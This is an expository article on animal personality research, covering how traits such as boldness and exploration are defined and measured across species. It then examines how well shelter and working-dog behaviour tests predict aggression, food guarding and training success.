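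Adolphs and Xu think this stretches the word too far. They argue that we need the concept of personality only when behaviour is too complex to explain efficiently without psychology. Calling a person extraverted, for example, helps explain many things that would take far longer to describe in terms of nerve cells. A lasting difference in memory alone doesn't count as personality, because we can simply call it a difference in memory. Personality has to be connected with other processes, such as emotion, attention and decision-making. On this view, people, monkeys, dogs and probably rodents have personalities, fish and octopuses are uncertain cases, and anemones are excluded unless much better evidence appears.

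The two sides also disagree about rigid behaviour. Briffa and Greenaway suggest that personality may be especially pronounced in animals with simple nervous systems, which can do little to adjust their behaviour. Adolphs and Xu expect the expression of a personality trait to vary with the situation, as when an extravert is quieter while tired. They would see behaviour that hardly changes across very different situations as a sign that no psychological explanation is needed. But the anemones faced only one situation, so their repeatability of 0.84 can't establish that they are rigid in this sense.

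The minimal definition of personality would include running speed and tremor, since both can differ between individuals for years, yet few people would call a tremor part of someone's personality. Ecologists could require that the difference lie in how individuals respond to information about their surroundings, which Briffa and Greenaway describe as the usual assumption. This would exclude tremor and top speed but still include an animal's decision to run from a shadow. Researchers would then have to show that an anemone stays closed because of how it responds to danger, not because it is large or cold.

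The richer definition excludes both examples. It excludes the tremor because a tremor does not help to explain what the person notices, wants or decides. Sensitivity to context would not be enough to exclude it, since stress often makes a human tremor worse. The definition is less clear in other cases. Adolphs and Xu leave open how many psychological processes an animal needs to meet it, and an explanation that seems efficient today may lose its advantage if physiologists find a simpler one.

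| Difference between individuals | Any repeatable behaviour | Repeatable response to surroundings | Part of a wider psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top running speed | Yes | No | No |
| Tremor | Yes | No | No |
| Anemone's time to reopen | Yes | Not yet shown | No, on present evidence |
| Squid's boldness under threat | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Octopus's avoidance | If it lasts | If it lasts | Uncertain |

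Octopuses could move out of the uncertain category. When Mather and Anderson wired shut some clams that giant Pacific octopuses normally pull apart, the octopuses switched to drilling or chipping the shells. This is evidence of flexible problem-solving from outside personality testing. The next step would be to find out whether this flexibility is connected to personality, for instance whether avoidant octopuses persist longer with a method that has stopped working. *Octopus vulgaris Exhibits Interindividual Differences in Behavioural and Problem-Solving Performance* examines both kinds of difference in the same species. If avoidance also predicted how an octopus divides its attention or weighs a risky meal, it would be much harder to dismiss as a merely physical difference, like a limp.

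## Standardized temperament tests: do they measure what they are named after?

Most standardized tests produce a number, such as the seconds an animal takes to approach a new object, and researchers then decide which trait that number measures. Mather and Anderson, for example, chose the name "avoidance" for what they had measured in their octopuses.

### The common tests

In *Animal personality*, Carter, Feeney and colleagues (2012) reviewed the tests that behavioural ecologists use and found that researchers had used several tests for one trait and one test for several traits.

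| Test | What the researcher does | Names researchers have given the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Open field | Puts the animal in an unfamiliar arena or lets it enter | Exploration, activity, boldness, fear, emotionality |
| Emergence | Times how long the animal takes to leave a shelter | Boldness, fearfulness |
| Novel object | Presents an unfamiliar thing or food | Boldness, exploration |
| Model predator | Presents a stuffed snake or a similar threat | Boldness, anxiety |
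| Approach by a stranger | Walks towards the animal | Boldness, docility, tameness, fearfulness |

Small details can change what a test measures. An animal's movements in an open field probably reflect curiosity if it can choose whether to leave its refuge and enter, but more likely reflect fear or anxiety if a researcher puts it there with no way out. In *The relationship between learning speed and personality is age- and task-dependent*, researchers placed red junglefowl chicks one at a time in a dark arena with a metal grid over it, then turned on the lights. For ten minutes they recorded the chick's behaviour, including how many of the arena's six imaginary sections it visited. They used this one test to measure both exploration and boldness, although the chick could not leave.

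Some tests also combine several of the situations in the table. In *Sex, body size, and boldness shape the seasonal foraging habitat selection*, a person pushed an inflatable pink toy cow on a five-metre pole to within about a metre of southern elephant seals, and the researchers called the seals' reactions boldness. But each seal faced an unfamiliar object, something moving towards it and a person, so a seal bothered by only one of these could get the same score as a seal bothered by only another.

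### Four reasons for a slow approach

Suppose four chimpanzees are slow to approach a new crate. One is afraid of it, one is not curious, one has just eaten and isn't looking for food, and one has a sore hip. They all get the same score on the novel-object test. Three further trials would show why each one was slow.

| Reason | New crate | New crate with banana | Familiar crate with banana | Walking to a friend |
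|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Slow | Slow | Quick | Quick |
| Low curiosity | Slow | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| Low hunger | Slow | Slow | Slow | Quick |
| Sore hip | Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow |

Real results will seldom be this neat, because an animal can be both well fed and afraid, but even one control trial can prevent a mistake. In *Seasonal changes in neophobia and its consistency in rooks*, dominant rooks were more likely than subordinate ones to approach a food bowl with a new object present, though only outside the breeding season. The dominant birds were also more likely to approach the bowl when there was no object, so the difference probably came from access to food. Without that control, it would have looked like a difference in fear of new things.

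*Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* tested whether Barbary and rhesus macaques would approach a food box and then a new object. Half of the Barbary macaques and 67.8 per cent of the rhesus macaques approached the box, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 7.5 per cent of the Barbary macaques then approached the new object, compared with 40.7 per cent of the rhesus macaques. Given the food box result, hunger or poor health is unlikely to explain this gap. The researchers concluded that rhesus macaques were bolder, but the animals may instead have been more curious.

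Researchers can also try to remove a possible influence on behavior before testing. In *Effects of Immediate or Delayed Estradiol on Behavior in Old Menopausal Macaques*, the monkeys ate their morning meal about two hours before the tests so that hunger would not affect the results.

Controls of this kind usually compare averages, which can't establish why individuals differ. *Social vocalizations indicate behavioural type in Glossophagine bats* reports that 52 bats fed less with a light on than with it off. The researchers took this as evidence that the test "truly" measured boldness. It is good evidence that the light deterred bats in general, but the bats that fed least under it may have been the least hungry rather than the most timid.

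### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, a way to check several measures against one another. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlate every measure with every other. Here are invented results for a large group of chimpanzees, with reliabilities in brackets.

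| | Boldness test | Boldness rating | Sociability test | Sociability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness test | (0.70) | | | |
| Boldness rating | 0.50 | (0.80) | | |
| Sociability test | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.65) | |
| Sociability rating | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

The two measures of boldness correlate at 0.50 and the two measures of sociability at 0.45, which is evidence of convergent validity. Measures of different traits correlate less strongly, which is evidence of discriminant validity. However, the two tests correlate at 0.30 and the two ratings at 0.35, while a test of one trait and a rating of the other correlate at only 0.10 or 0.12. The extra correlation probably comes from the shared method. For example, a lively chimpanzee may hurry towards whatever it meets in a test, and a keeper may give a favourite high scores for everything.

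If the 0.50 and the 0.30 were swapped, the boldness test would correlate more strongly with a test of a different trait than with a rating of the same trait. Its scores might then mainly reflect how chimpanzees behave in tests rather than how bold they are.

Behavioural ecologists often have only one method, recording behaviour, so Carter and colleagues suggest using several tests. For example, if scores on a novel-object test correlate with exploration of an open field but not with aggression, the test probably measures exploration. If they correlate with aggression but not with exploration of the open field, Carter and colleagues would conclude that the novel-object and aggression tests both measure boldness.

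The second conclusion is doubtful. Ecologists treat aggression and boldness in Huntingford's sticklebacks as two linked traits, not as one trait measured twice. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation fits either interpretation. The size of the correlation can help decide between them. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.6 and measure exactly the same trait, they should correlate at about 0.6. A correlation of 0.25 would suggest two traits that are only loosely linked.

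### Baboons, chickadees and other disagreements

Carter, Marshall and colleagues (2012), in *How not to measure boldness*, compared two supposed tests of boldness in 57 wild chacma baboons in Namibia over three years. Carter et al. (2014) describe the procedure in *Personality predicts the propensity for social learning in a wild primate*. The researchers waited until a baboon was alone and moving between feeding places, then put something beside its path. In one test they used an unfamiliar food, such as a hard-boiled egg dyed green or a piece of orange, and timed how long the baboon inspected and handled it. In the other they used a stuffed puff adder, a venomous snake, and noted reactions such as calling, baring teeth or backing away.

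The baboons' responses to the snake did not correlate with their responses to the food. The baboons that showed the most alarm at the snake also inspected it the longest, so a researcher who recorded only inspection time might have called them the boldest animals in the troop.

Low reliability is one possible reason for the missing correlation. Repeatability across years was 0.26 for the food test and 0.34 for the snake test, so single trials of each should correlate at no more than about 0.30 (√(0.26 × 0.34)). Most of the baboons had about three trials, and averages of three could correlate at a little over 0.5, which researchers would be unlikely to miss with 57 animals. A missing correlation is therefore much more informative after three years of testing than after one.

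Carter and colleagues kept the name "boldness" for the response to food and called the response to the snake "anxiety". The later experiment gives some support for treating these as separate traits. Bolder baboons tended to improve more at a feeding task after watching an experienced baboon, and so did more anxious ones, which would be odd if anxiety were just the opposite of boldness. But only 16 baboons took part in the main social learning trials with unfamiliar food, and their first trial was also their boldness test. The name "anxiety" also needs its own evidence, such as a finding that baboons alarmed by the snake scratch themselves more on ordinary days.

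Tests that don't involve predators can disagree too. Fox and colleagues (2009) measured how mountain chickadees, small North American songbirds, explored a new place and a new object. The two scores did not correlate, although other researchers had treated such tests as interchangeable. In great tits, which belong to the same family, the corresponding scores do correlate. A test that works in one species may therefore need checking even in a close relative.

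House sparrows gave results similar to those of the chickadees. *Exploration of A novel environment is not correlated with object neophobia* (2023) found no correlation between how 23 wild-caught sparrows responded to new places and how they responded to new objects. However, the new place contained nothing the sparrows wanted, so they may have entered it because they were attracted to new places, not because they lacked fear. In *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia*, Dusang, Henry and colleagues (2025) therefore put familiar food dishes in the new place, tested 26 sparrows, and again found no correlation.

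The improved design makes this result more convincing, but with 26 birds a true correlation of 0.4 would be statistically significant only about half the time. Catching the birds may also have narrowed the range of personalities in the sample. In *Personality in agama lizards and chacma baboons*, Carter found that bolder lizards were easier to trap, and showed by simulation that this bias can make correlations between behaviours look too small.

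When tests of the same trait give conflicting results, researchers still have to decide which test is wrong. Burns (2008) gave guppies three tests meant to measure boldness. The open-field and emergence tests correlated with each other, but neither correlated with the novel-object test, and Burns concluded that researchers should not use the novel-object test to measure boldness in guppies. But the open-field and emergence tests both require a fish to move into an open space, which may be why they correlated. Their correlation is therefore weaker evidence that they measure boldness than a correlation between less similar tests would be.

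### Names that mislead

Psychologists call using one label for two different traits a jingle fallacy, and using two labels for the same trait a jangle fallacy. It is a jingle fallacy if one article uses "boldness" for a baboon's interest in a green egg and another uses it for a baboon's calm near a snake. The macaque study that controlled for hunger combined such reactions in a single "Bold Score", adding up how quickly each monkey inspected a kiwi or similar fruit, a toy bird, Mr. Potato Head and a rubber snake with apple on top. If these reactions are as unrelated in macaques as they were in baboons, two monkeys with the same total may have little in common.

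"Sociability" has the same problem. *Broader horizons for animal personality research* lists studies that measured it as a cowbird's tendency to approach another cowbird, the time a lizard spent in a hiding place that smelled of other lizards, and a chimpanzee's grooming and number of near neighbours.

The snake tests may be an example of a jangle fallacy. *Common marmosets show social plasticity and group-level similarity in personality* uses a snake test as "the most explicit measure of boldness", but acknowledges a different interpretation. If marmosets and baboons respond to snakes for the same reason, a reader who searches for research on anxiety will miss the marmosets, and one who searches for boldness may misread the baboons.

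### How five categories became a template

*Integrating animal temperament within ecology and evolution* (Réale, Reader and colleagues, 2007) tried to reduce this confusion by defining traits according to the situation in which they are measured. Boldness is an animal's reaction to a risky but familiar situation, and exploration is its reaction to a new one. Activity is its general level of activity, preferably measured where nothing is new or dangerous. Aggressiveness is its hostile reaction to members of its own species, and sociability is its non-aggressive reaction to their presence or absence.

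With these definitions, an ecologist can study temperament without claiming to know what an animal feels, but still has to decide what the animal finds risky. Réale and colleagues concede that an animal may take a new object for a predator. Their own article describes the great tits' "boldness towards novel objects", which their definitions would classify as exploration. The baboon researchers called the response to new food boldness and the response to a threat anxiety, which is almost the reverse of those definitions.

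Réale and colleagues called their scheme "a working tool, and not an exhaustive list", and expected to refine it once enough was known about many species. Instead it became what *Broader horizons for animal personality research* calls the "blueprint" for the field. Researchers typically choose one or two of the five traits and borrow a test from work on another species. This can leave out the traits that matter most to the animal, as a questionnaire can leave out food orientation. For example, friendliness towards companions may matter more to a baboon in a stable group than to a solitary hermit crab, which has more need to avoid predators. Mothers in many species also differ consistently in how they treat their young, and young Japanese macaques with rejecting mothers become independent earlier.

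Bell (2017), a stickleback biologist, writes that nobody yet knows whether personality within a species fits a five-factor model, let alone whether the same model fits many species. Bell suggests choosing traits for their importance to the animal's ecology and fitness. Ecological importance is a better reason to study boldness than the trait's popularity, but judging it requires knowing a good deal about the species first.

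### The case for tests and how to improve them

Tests have advantages over ratings and everyday observation. Every animal meets the same situation, and scoring requires little interpretation. Tests are also quick, and researchers can use them to study reactions that they might otherwise wait months to see.

*Personality of Wild Male Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)* used them for this last reason. The researchers hid a loudspeaker 10 to 20 metres from a male and played either a dog's bark or a donkey's bray. The macaques sometimes met dogs and gave alarm calls, but they were unfamiliar with donkeys, so the bark represented danger and the bray represented novelty. The researchers played each sound up to three times, at least three weeks apart, and combined the results with observations of everyday behaviour.

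The case for comparing scores across species is weaker. The same test can present two species with different situations. An open arena, for example, may frighten an animal whose predators hunt in the open more than one whose predators hunt in dense cover. Researchers may have to change the test to make it equally meaningful for both species, but then the scores are no longer directly comparable.

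The review by Carter and colleagues recommends using at least two tests for each trait and predicting in advance which scores should correlate. Otherwise researchers can explain any result afterwards, taking a correlation as proof that the tests are valid or the lack of one as proof that behaviour depends on the situation. Researchers should also avoid situations so strong that all the animals react alike. A time limit can similarly hide differences between animals. Baboons that did not approach the food within 150 seconds were all scored at 150, even though some might have approached a minute later and others never.

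Repeating the test shows whether differences between animals last, but an object is new only once. The baboon researchers therefore used a different food each year. In *Fear and Exploration in European Starlings (Sturnus vulgaris)*, the birds encountered three different objects. Cronbach's alpha for their delay before pecking was 0.60, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.33 between pairs of tests. But even the average delay across all three objects could reflect hunger.

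Researchers therefore also need evidence from outside the tests. Carter found that wild agama lizards' risk-taking in a test was related to how much time they spent in conspicuous places, as we would expect if the test measured willingness to take risks. Researchers long assumed that rats' defecation in an open field was a sign of emotionality, and accepted the measure with more confidence after a study compared it with the rats' physiological responses.

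*Evaluating animal personalities* (Carter, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) compared the food test with ratings of 58 baboons by up to seven people who had followed the troops for at least three months but had not seen the tests. Their ratings of boldness correlated at 0.56 with a score based mainly on how long a baboon inspected and handled the food. A separate score, based mainly on how quickly the baboon approached and first touched the food, was not significantly related to the ratings. Yet many researchers use speed of approach as their main measure of boldness.

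## Predicting what dogs will do: shelters and working-dog programmes

A dog in an animal shelter can be killed because of its score on a behaviour test, whereas a baboon comes to no harm if a researcher mistakes its curiosity for boldness. *Is this dog dangerous?* (Hoffman, 2017) reports that the Maricopa County shelter in Phoenix, Arizona, killed 536 dogs for their behaviour in the first half of 2016, most of them because of test results. A new director stopped the testing in January 2017, and the shelter relied instead on owners' reports and staff observations. By late June it had killed 31 dogs for aggression. The difference is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because "behaviour" covers more than aggression.

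These tests usually last 10 to 20 minutes. An evaluator might show the dog a toddler-sized doll, a hooded person shaking a cane or an unfamiliar dog on a leash. To test for food guarding, the evaluator waits until the dog is eating, then uses a rubber or plastic hand on a rod to pull the bowl away and touch the dog's cheek (Mohan-Gibbons, Dolan and colleagues, 2018, *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment*). Some dogs keep eating, while others stiffen, growl or bite the hand. In a survey of 77 American shelters, about half considered food-guarding dogs unadoptable (cited in McGuire, Orantes and colleagues, 2020, *Abilities of Canine Shelter Behavioral Evaluations and Owner Surrender Profiles to Predict*).

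Passing a dangerous dog can also lead to a death. Hoffman describes a dog called Blue, whose previous owner had given him up for biting a child. Blue's test in New York City showed nothing remarkable, and within hours of his eventual adoption he killed a 90-year-old woman.

### How often a failing dog is dangerous

The sensitivity of a test is the share of dangerous dogs that fail it, and its specificity is the share of safe dogs that pass. Prevalence is the share of tested dogs that are dangerous. But a shelter worker whose dog has failed needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of failing dogs that are dangerous.

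Suppose a shelter tests 1,000 dogs, 10 per cent of which are dangerous, using a test with 80 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Pass | 20 | 720 | 740 |

Only 80 of the 260 failing dogs are dangerous, or 31 per cent. Safe dogs are nine times as common as dangerous ones, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than true ones. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, the positive predictive value is

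*Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

If only 1 per cent of the dogs are dangerous, the same test produces 8 true alarms and 198 false ones, so its positive predictive value falls to about 4 per cent.

The test is still informative. When the prevalence is 10 per cent, failing raises the probability that a dog is dangerous from 10 to 31 per cent, and passing lowers it to under 3 per cent. Whether this is good enough depends on what the shelter does next. If it kills every failing dog, 180 safe dogs die along with the 80 dangerous ones. If it only assesses them further, each false alarm takes some staff time.

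A second, equally accurate test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If the shelter rejected only dogs that failed both, it would reject 64 dangerous dogs and 36 safe ones, for a positive predictive value of 64 per cent. But it would also pass 36 dangerous dogs instead of 20. If it rejected dogs that failed either test, it would reject 96 dangerous dogs but also 324 safe ones. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because a dog that snaps because kennel noise terrifies it may well fail both tests.

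### Patronek and Bradley's calculation

Patronek and Bradley (2016), in *No better than flipping a coin*, applied this reasoning to shelters. They thought no one had established the sensitivity and specificity of a shelter test, and that probably no one could. So they borrowed figures from a meta-analysis of tools for predicting violence and other crime in people, and added an optimistic guess of 85 per cent for both sensitivity and specificity.

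Their prevalence figures came from surveys. Of American owners who had given up a dog, 46 per cent blamed a problem with the pet. Of those, 35 per cent described the problem as aggression, which is about 16 per cent of all owners who had given up a dog. Dividing the number of people bitten each year by the number of dogs gives just under 9 per cent. Counting only bites for which someone sought medical attention lowers the figure to about 1.3 per cent.

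| Source of the test's accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human violence | 92% | 36% | 16% | 22% |
| Predicting human crime | 41% | 80% | 16% | 28% |
| Optimistic guess | 85% | 85% | 16% | 52% |
| Predicting human violence | 92% | 36% | 9% | 12% |
| Predicting human crime | 41% | 80% | 9% | 17% |
| Predicting human violence | 92% | 36% | 1.3% | 2% |

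Patronek and Bradley misleadingly compared failing a test to a coin toss, concluding that for any plausible combination of figures it is not much more informative, and often less. If a shelter tossed a coin for each dog, only 16 per cent of the dogs it rejected would be dangerous, the same as among all its dogs. With the optimistic test, 52 per cent of the rejected dogs would be dangerous, more than three times the coin's rate. With the test that has the accuracy of violence prediction, 22 per cent would be, which is only slightly better than the coin.

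The result also depends on the figures borrowed from human crime prediction. Patronek and Bradley themselves cite a 2007 study by Planta and De Meester, who tested 330 pet dogs outdoors and asked the owners how the dogs behaved at home. Under the more lenient of two rules for failing a dog, the test had a sensitivity of 67 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. With a prevalence of 16 per cent, this would give a positive predictive value of 72 per cent. A shelter should not expect to do as well, because these dogs had not recently lost their homes, and many belonged to clients of behaviour consultants and had problems that may have been easy to detect. Still, the crime-prediction figures seem unlikely to be a better guide to dog tests than figures from this study.

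Bradley works for the National Canine Research Council and Patronek is a paid consultant to it, as their article discloses. These ties matter mainly for the choice of inputs, since anyone can check the arithmetic. In its summary of the article, the National Canine Research Council (*No better than flipping a coin*) writes that Bradley and Patronek always chose the numbers most favourable to the tests, but the figures from Planta and De Meester would have been more favourable.

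In 2019 Patronek, Bradley and Elizabeth Arps, another employee of the National Canine Research Council, published a review of 17 studies of shelter tests. Five of the studies reported whether raters agreed, and only three of those found acceptable agreement, according to the council's *What is the evidence for reliability and validity of behavior evaluations for shelter dogs?* No study checked whether a test gave similar results in different shelters. The review distinguishes predictive validity, a correlation between scores and later behaviour across a group, from predictive ability, the accuracy of predictions about individual dogs. A test with some predictive validity can still be wrong about most of the dogs that fail it.

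In the studies that allowed a calculation, most of which tested pets, an average of 35 per cent of the dogs that failed were false alarms. The reviewers estimated that the figure would be 64 per cent in shelters, where they expected problem behaviour to be rarer. They also warned that raw agreement can be misleading. In one study, the test result matched the dog's biting behaviour at home for 81.8 per cent of dogs, but agreement fell to 42 per cent after a correction for chance. If one dog in ten bites, a person who calls every dog safe will be right nine times out of ten. *In Short* (2019), a news column of the American Veterinary Medical Association, quotes the reviewers' call for a moratorium on using the tests "as the sole determinant of a dog's fate", which is narrower than a call to abolish them.

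### What adopters report

A more direct way to judge a test is to check how dogs behave in their new homes. Amy Marder and colleagues did this with 97 dogs, including 20 that had guarded food in the shelter, as McGuire and colleagues recount. Of those 20 dogs, 11 (55 per cent) also guarded food at home, compared with 17 of the other 77 (22 per cent). The test missed 17 of the 28 dogs that guarded food at home, so its sensitivity was only 39 per cent, although its specificity was 87 per cent.

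Dogs that failed the test were two and a half times as likely to guard food at home, a gap that would rarely arise by chance, so Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues go too far when they write that the result had "little bearing" on what these dogs did there. Still, a shelter that assumed every failing dog would guard food at home would be wrong about almost half of them.

McGuire and colleagues then surveyed the adopters of 139 dogs from a shelter in New York State, 4 to 12 weeks after adoption. Staff had classified 20 of the dogs as guarding food or other possessions. The table shows the share that growled, snarled, snapped or bit in each situation, leaving out dogs whose adopters never tried that situation.

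| What a family member did | Dogs that guarded in the shelter | Dogs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Took away toys, bones or other valued objects | 9 of 19 (47%) | 13 of 117 (11%) |
| Took away food | 6 of 18 (33%) | 3 of 114 (3%) |
| Retrieved something the dog had taken | 4 of 17 (24%) | 5 of 112 (4%) |
| Approached the dog while it was eating | 2 of 20 (10%) | 2 of 118 (2%) |
| Approached its favourite sleeping place | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 118 (3%) |

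The test was most closely related to behaviour in the situation it imitates. Dogs that failed were almost 13 times as likely as the others to react when someone took their food. But two thirds of the dogs that failed did not react, because few dogs in either group did. The test therefore had a low positive predictive value despite the strong association.

Most of the reactions were growls or snarls. Only four dogs snapped or bit when someone took a valued object, and three of those had passed the test. Shelter staff had also warned people who adopted guarding dogs and given them training tips, which may have affected their reports by reducing the guarding or making them quicker to notice it.

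Patronek and Bradley recommend collecting histories from previous owners. Previous owners had described guarding in 13 of the 44 dogs with complete records, and five of those 13 (38 per cent) guarded valued objects in their new homes. The corresponding figure for the shelter test was 47 per cent, but there were too few dogs to tell which source is better.

Clay, Paterson and colleagues (2020), in *Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?*, studied a behaviour test at a shelter in Queensland, Australia. The test had 11 parts, took about 15 minutes and used props including a plastic hand, a toddler doll and a fake cat. One month after adoption, the owners of 123 dogs answered a telephone survey. Dogs that had been friendly, fearful or anxious in the test tended to show related behaviour at home, but the test did not reliably predict aggression, food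 guarding or problems when the dog was alone.

The result for aggression is weak evidence about the test. The shelter had scheduled 50 of the 955 dogs it assessed for euthanasia and sent 133 for behaviour modification, and Clay and colleagues acknowledge that it did not rehome the dogs with the most relevant problems. Only one dog had been aggressive towards the stranger and only one towards the doll, too few to base predictions on. The test's failure to predict problems when dogs were alone is more informative, because about half of the dogs had shown these problems in the test.

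### Dropping the food-guarding item

The injury rate did not change significantly when nine American shelters stopped testing dogs for food guarding, though it should have risen if the test protected people. Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues asked the shelters to assess dogs as usual for two months and then leave out the food-guarding item for two months. Altogether 14,180 dogs entered the shelters, and staff, volunteers and adopters reported only 104 injuries of any kind.

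Mohan-Gibbons and colleagues recommend that shelters drop the item, and the low number of injuries supports this. But the share of adopted dogs returned to the shelter rose from 10 to 13 per cent, a difference the researchers consider too small to matter. That is about 125 extra returns among the 4,094 dogs adopted in the second period. The rise may have had nothing to do with dropping the item, since every shelter dropped it at the same time of year and none kept using it for comparison.

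They also suggest that staff will notice the most serious food guarders without a test, but many severe guarders probably went unnoticed in the second period. The suggestion is based on the proportion of identified guarders that were severe cases, which was 17 per cent in both periods. Staff identified 207 guarders in the second period, down from 571, so the number of severe cases they identified must have fallen from about 97 to about 35.

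Food guarding was related to injuries after adoption, although these were rare. Adopters reported eight injuries from 316 guarders and 35 from about 7,600 other dogs, so the rate was more than five times as high for guarders. About 97 per cent of the adopted guarders caused no reported injury. Shelters had warned many adopters about guarding, which may have made those adopters more likely to report an injury, and the count included accidents such as a dog pulling someone over on a walk.

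### Using tests for care and matching

A shelter can also test dogs without using the results to choose which ones to euthanise. *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters* (Paterson, Phillips and colleagues, 2020) accepts that the tests predict problem behaviour less well than friendliness and sociability, but argues that they have positive uses. For example, a shelter can suggest a dog that likes strangers to a family that often has visitors, or give a nervous dog a quieter kennel.

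Bacon, a retriever mix in Hoffman's report, benefited from this approach. Although he bit the plastic hand hard, the veterinary behaviourist who tested him thought he would be fine in a household without young children if someone advised the owners. The overcrowded shelter could not arrange this, but a boarding business took him, found him such a home and taught the owners how to feed him.

The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (ASPCA) takes a similar view. Its *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* treats a test as one of nine sources of information, along with walks, playgroups, foster stays and reports from previous owners. It opposes killing a dog because of its behaviour in a single test or situation unless the aggression is "egregious", for example if the dog bites repeatedly and causes injury. Requiring confirmation from another source works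 like requiring a dog to fail two tests. It should work best when the other source is very different, such as a stay in a foster home, where kennel noise can't cause the same error.

Sheila D'Arpino, the research director of the animal charity Maddie's Fund, suggests testing fewer dogs. In a response from Maddie's Fund (2016), she argues that shelters should offer obviously friendly dogs for adoption immediately and save their behaviour staff for the doubtful cases. Problems would then be more common among the dogs tested, so a larger share of the dogs flagged would actually have one.

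Labels can harm dogs even when the shelter does not intend them as a verdict. Food guarders in the nine-shelter trial stayed an average of 13.6 days, compared with 9.9 days for dogs in general. Shelters killed 15.4 per cent of the guarders and 10.9 per cent of the other dogs, though often for reasons other than food guarding.

### Choosing dogs for work

Organisations that train guide dogs, police dogs and detection dogs use similar tests to predict which dogs will succeed. On average, only about half become fully operational, according to *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests Used* (Brady, Cracknell and colleagues, 2018). If 500 of 1,000 candidates are suitable, a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80 per cent will select 400 suitable dogs and 100 unsuitable ones, giving a positive predictive value of 80 per cent. This test is no more accurate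 than the shelter test, which was right about only 31 per cent of failing dogs because serious bites are much less common than success in training.

Brady and colleagues found 16 papers on behavioural tests for working dogs. Only four reported whether independent raters agreed, and only four whether dogs scored similarly when retested. Willingness to work predicted success for guide, police and detection dogs in most of the studies that measured it. The results for fear were contradictory. In one study, puppies that reacted less fearfully to a noise at seven weeks were less likely to pass police training later.

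*Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* (Bray, Otto and colleagues, 2021) summarises 33 studies of older puppies and adult dogs. At least some of the measures predicted the outcome in every study, but a study with dozens of measures will usually find a few significant results by chance. Findings are more convincing when they recur across studies and make sense for the job. Aggression, for example, counts against a guide dog but can help a police dog.

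A working-dog test can also resemble the job more closely than a shelter test resembles life in a family. Military patrol dogs have to search and bite, so evaluators can test them on a sample of the work. In a study of 1,000 candidates, those that searched with more focus and bit more firmly were more likely to qualify. A shelter evaluator who provokes a frightened dog with a plastic hand has to guess how it will behave months later among people it trusts.

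Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs*, tested 60 puppies from a breeding programme at Auburn University in Alabama. The puppies took the test at 3, 5 and 11 months and again after training. In one part, they searched a warehouse for hidden toys or, when older, for explosive powder. In another, they met a strange statue, a remote-controlled object and a sudden loud noise. In the third, a handler walked them past traffic, stairs and crowds. Buyers eventually chose 23 for detection work, and the programme kept five for breeding.

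Even at three months, puppies that recovered quickly from frightening things and coped well with noise and unfamiliar places were more likely to be among the 28 dogs that later succeeded. But the combined score for searching and interest in rewards did not predict success at any age, although searching was the part of the test most like the job. The programme had bred its dogs for searching, so they may have differed too little in this ability for it to affect which ones succeeded. Of the 32 unsuccessful dogs, 26 went on to do scent work in the laboratory, where they did not have to cope with crowds and traffic. A test that resembles the job is therefore most useful when it covers the parts of the job at which candidates fail.

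Lazarowski and colleagues report which scores were significantly related to success, but not how many puppies a trainer would have misjudged by relying on them. They also had no second group of puppies to check the result on. A programme would need both the error rate and such a check before rejecting puppies at three months.

### Trainers' ratings and coded behaviour

The people who raise or train a dog can also rate it from months of experience. Bray and colleagues call a test a "snapshot", whereas a puppy raiser has seen the dog in many places and moods. But raisers have no training in rating dogs, and one may call a dog "very excitable" when another would call it "normal". In the largest study Bray and colleagues list, puppy raisers rated 7,696 dogs being raised for guide and service work, and 27 of the 36 traits on the questionnaire were related to whether the dog qualified.

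In the Auburn study, trainers' ratings of the puppies partly agreed with the test results. Trainers rated traits such as stamina and interest in toys shortly before every test except the one at 11 months. These ratings correlated with the search scores, at 0.51 when the puppies were three months old and 0.71 after training. The trainers' ratings of fearfulness correlated less strongly with the puppies' reactions to frightening things, at 0.41 to 0.46.

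Evaluators can also score the test by coding or rating. Rooney and Clark (2021), in *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance*, cite research in which the two methods predicted success about equally well. This supports using ratings, which are usually quicker, but it concerns people watching the same dog in a standard situation. It does not show whether a trainer's memory of several months is as good as a test.

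Rooney and Clark also asked experienced dog handlers and trainers to rate filmed searches on 12 aspects of performance. The average ratings were reliable for most aspects, but individual raters understood the more abstract ones, such as independence, differently. Handlers often work alone, so there are no other ratings to average with theirs to reduce error. Rooney and Clark object to judging tests against whether a dog passes its training, since a pass does not distinguish an excellent dog from an adequate one. An organisation's own performance ratings may be no better, because few organisations have checked their reliability.

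### How early rejection hides errors

A shelter that kills every dog that fails its test can discover its mistakes only among the dogs that pass. In the example of 1,000 dogs, 720 of the 740 that pass are safe. Staff will see that 97 per cent of the dogs they rehome behave well and may credit the test, although 90 per cent would have behaved well if the shelter had rehomed every dog untested. They will never learn that 180 of the dogs they killed were safe. A 2007 study by Christensen and colleagues, which Patronek and Bradley discuss, followed dogs that had passed a shelter's test. Within 13 months, 40.9 per cent of them had lunged, growled, snarled, snapped or bitten. The shelter had killed all the dogs that failed, so the researchers could not find out how those dogs would have behaved.

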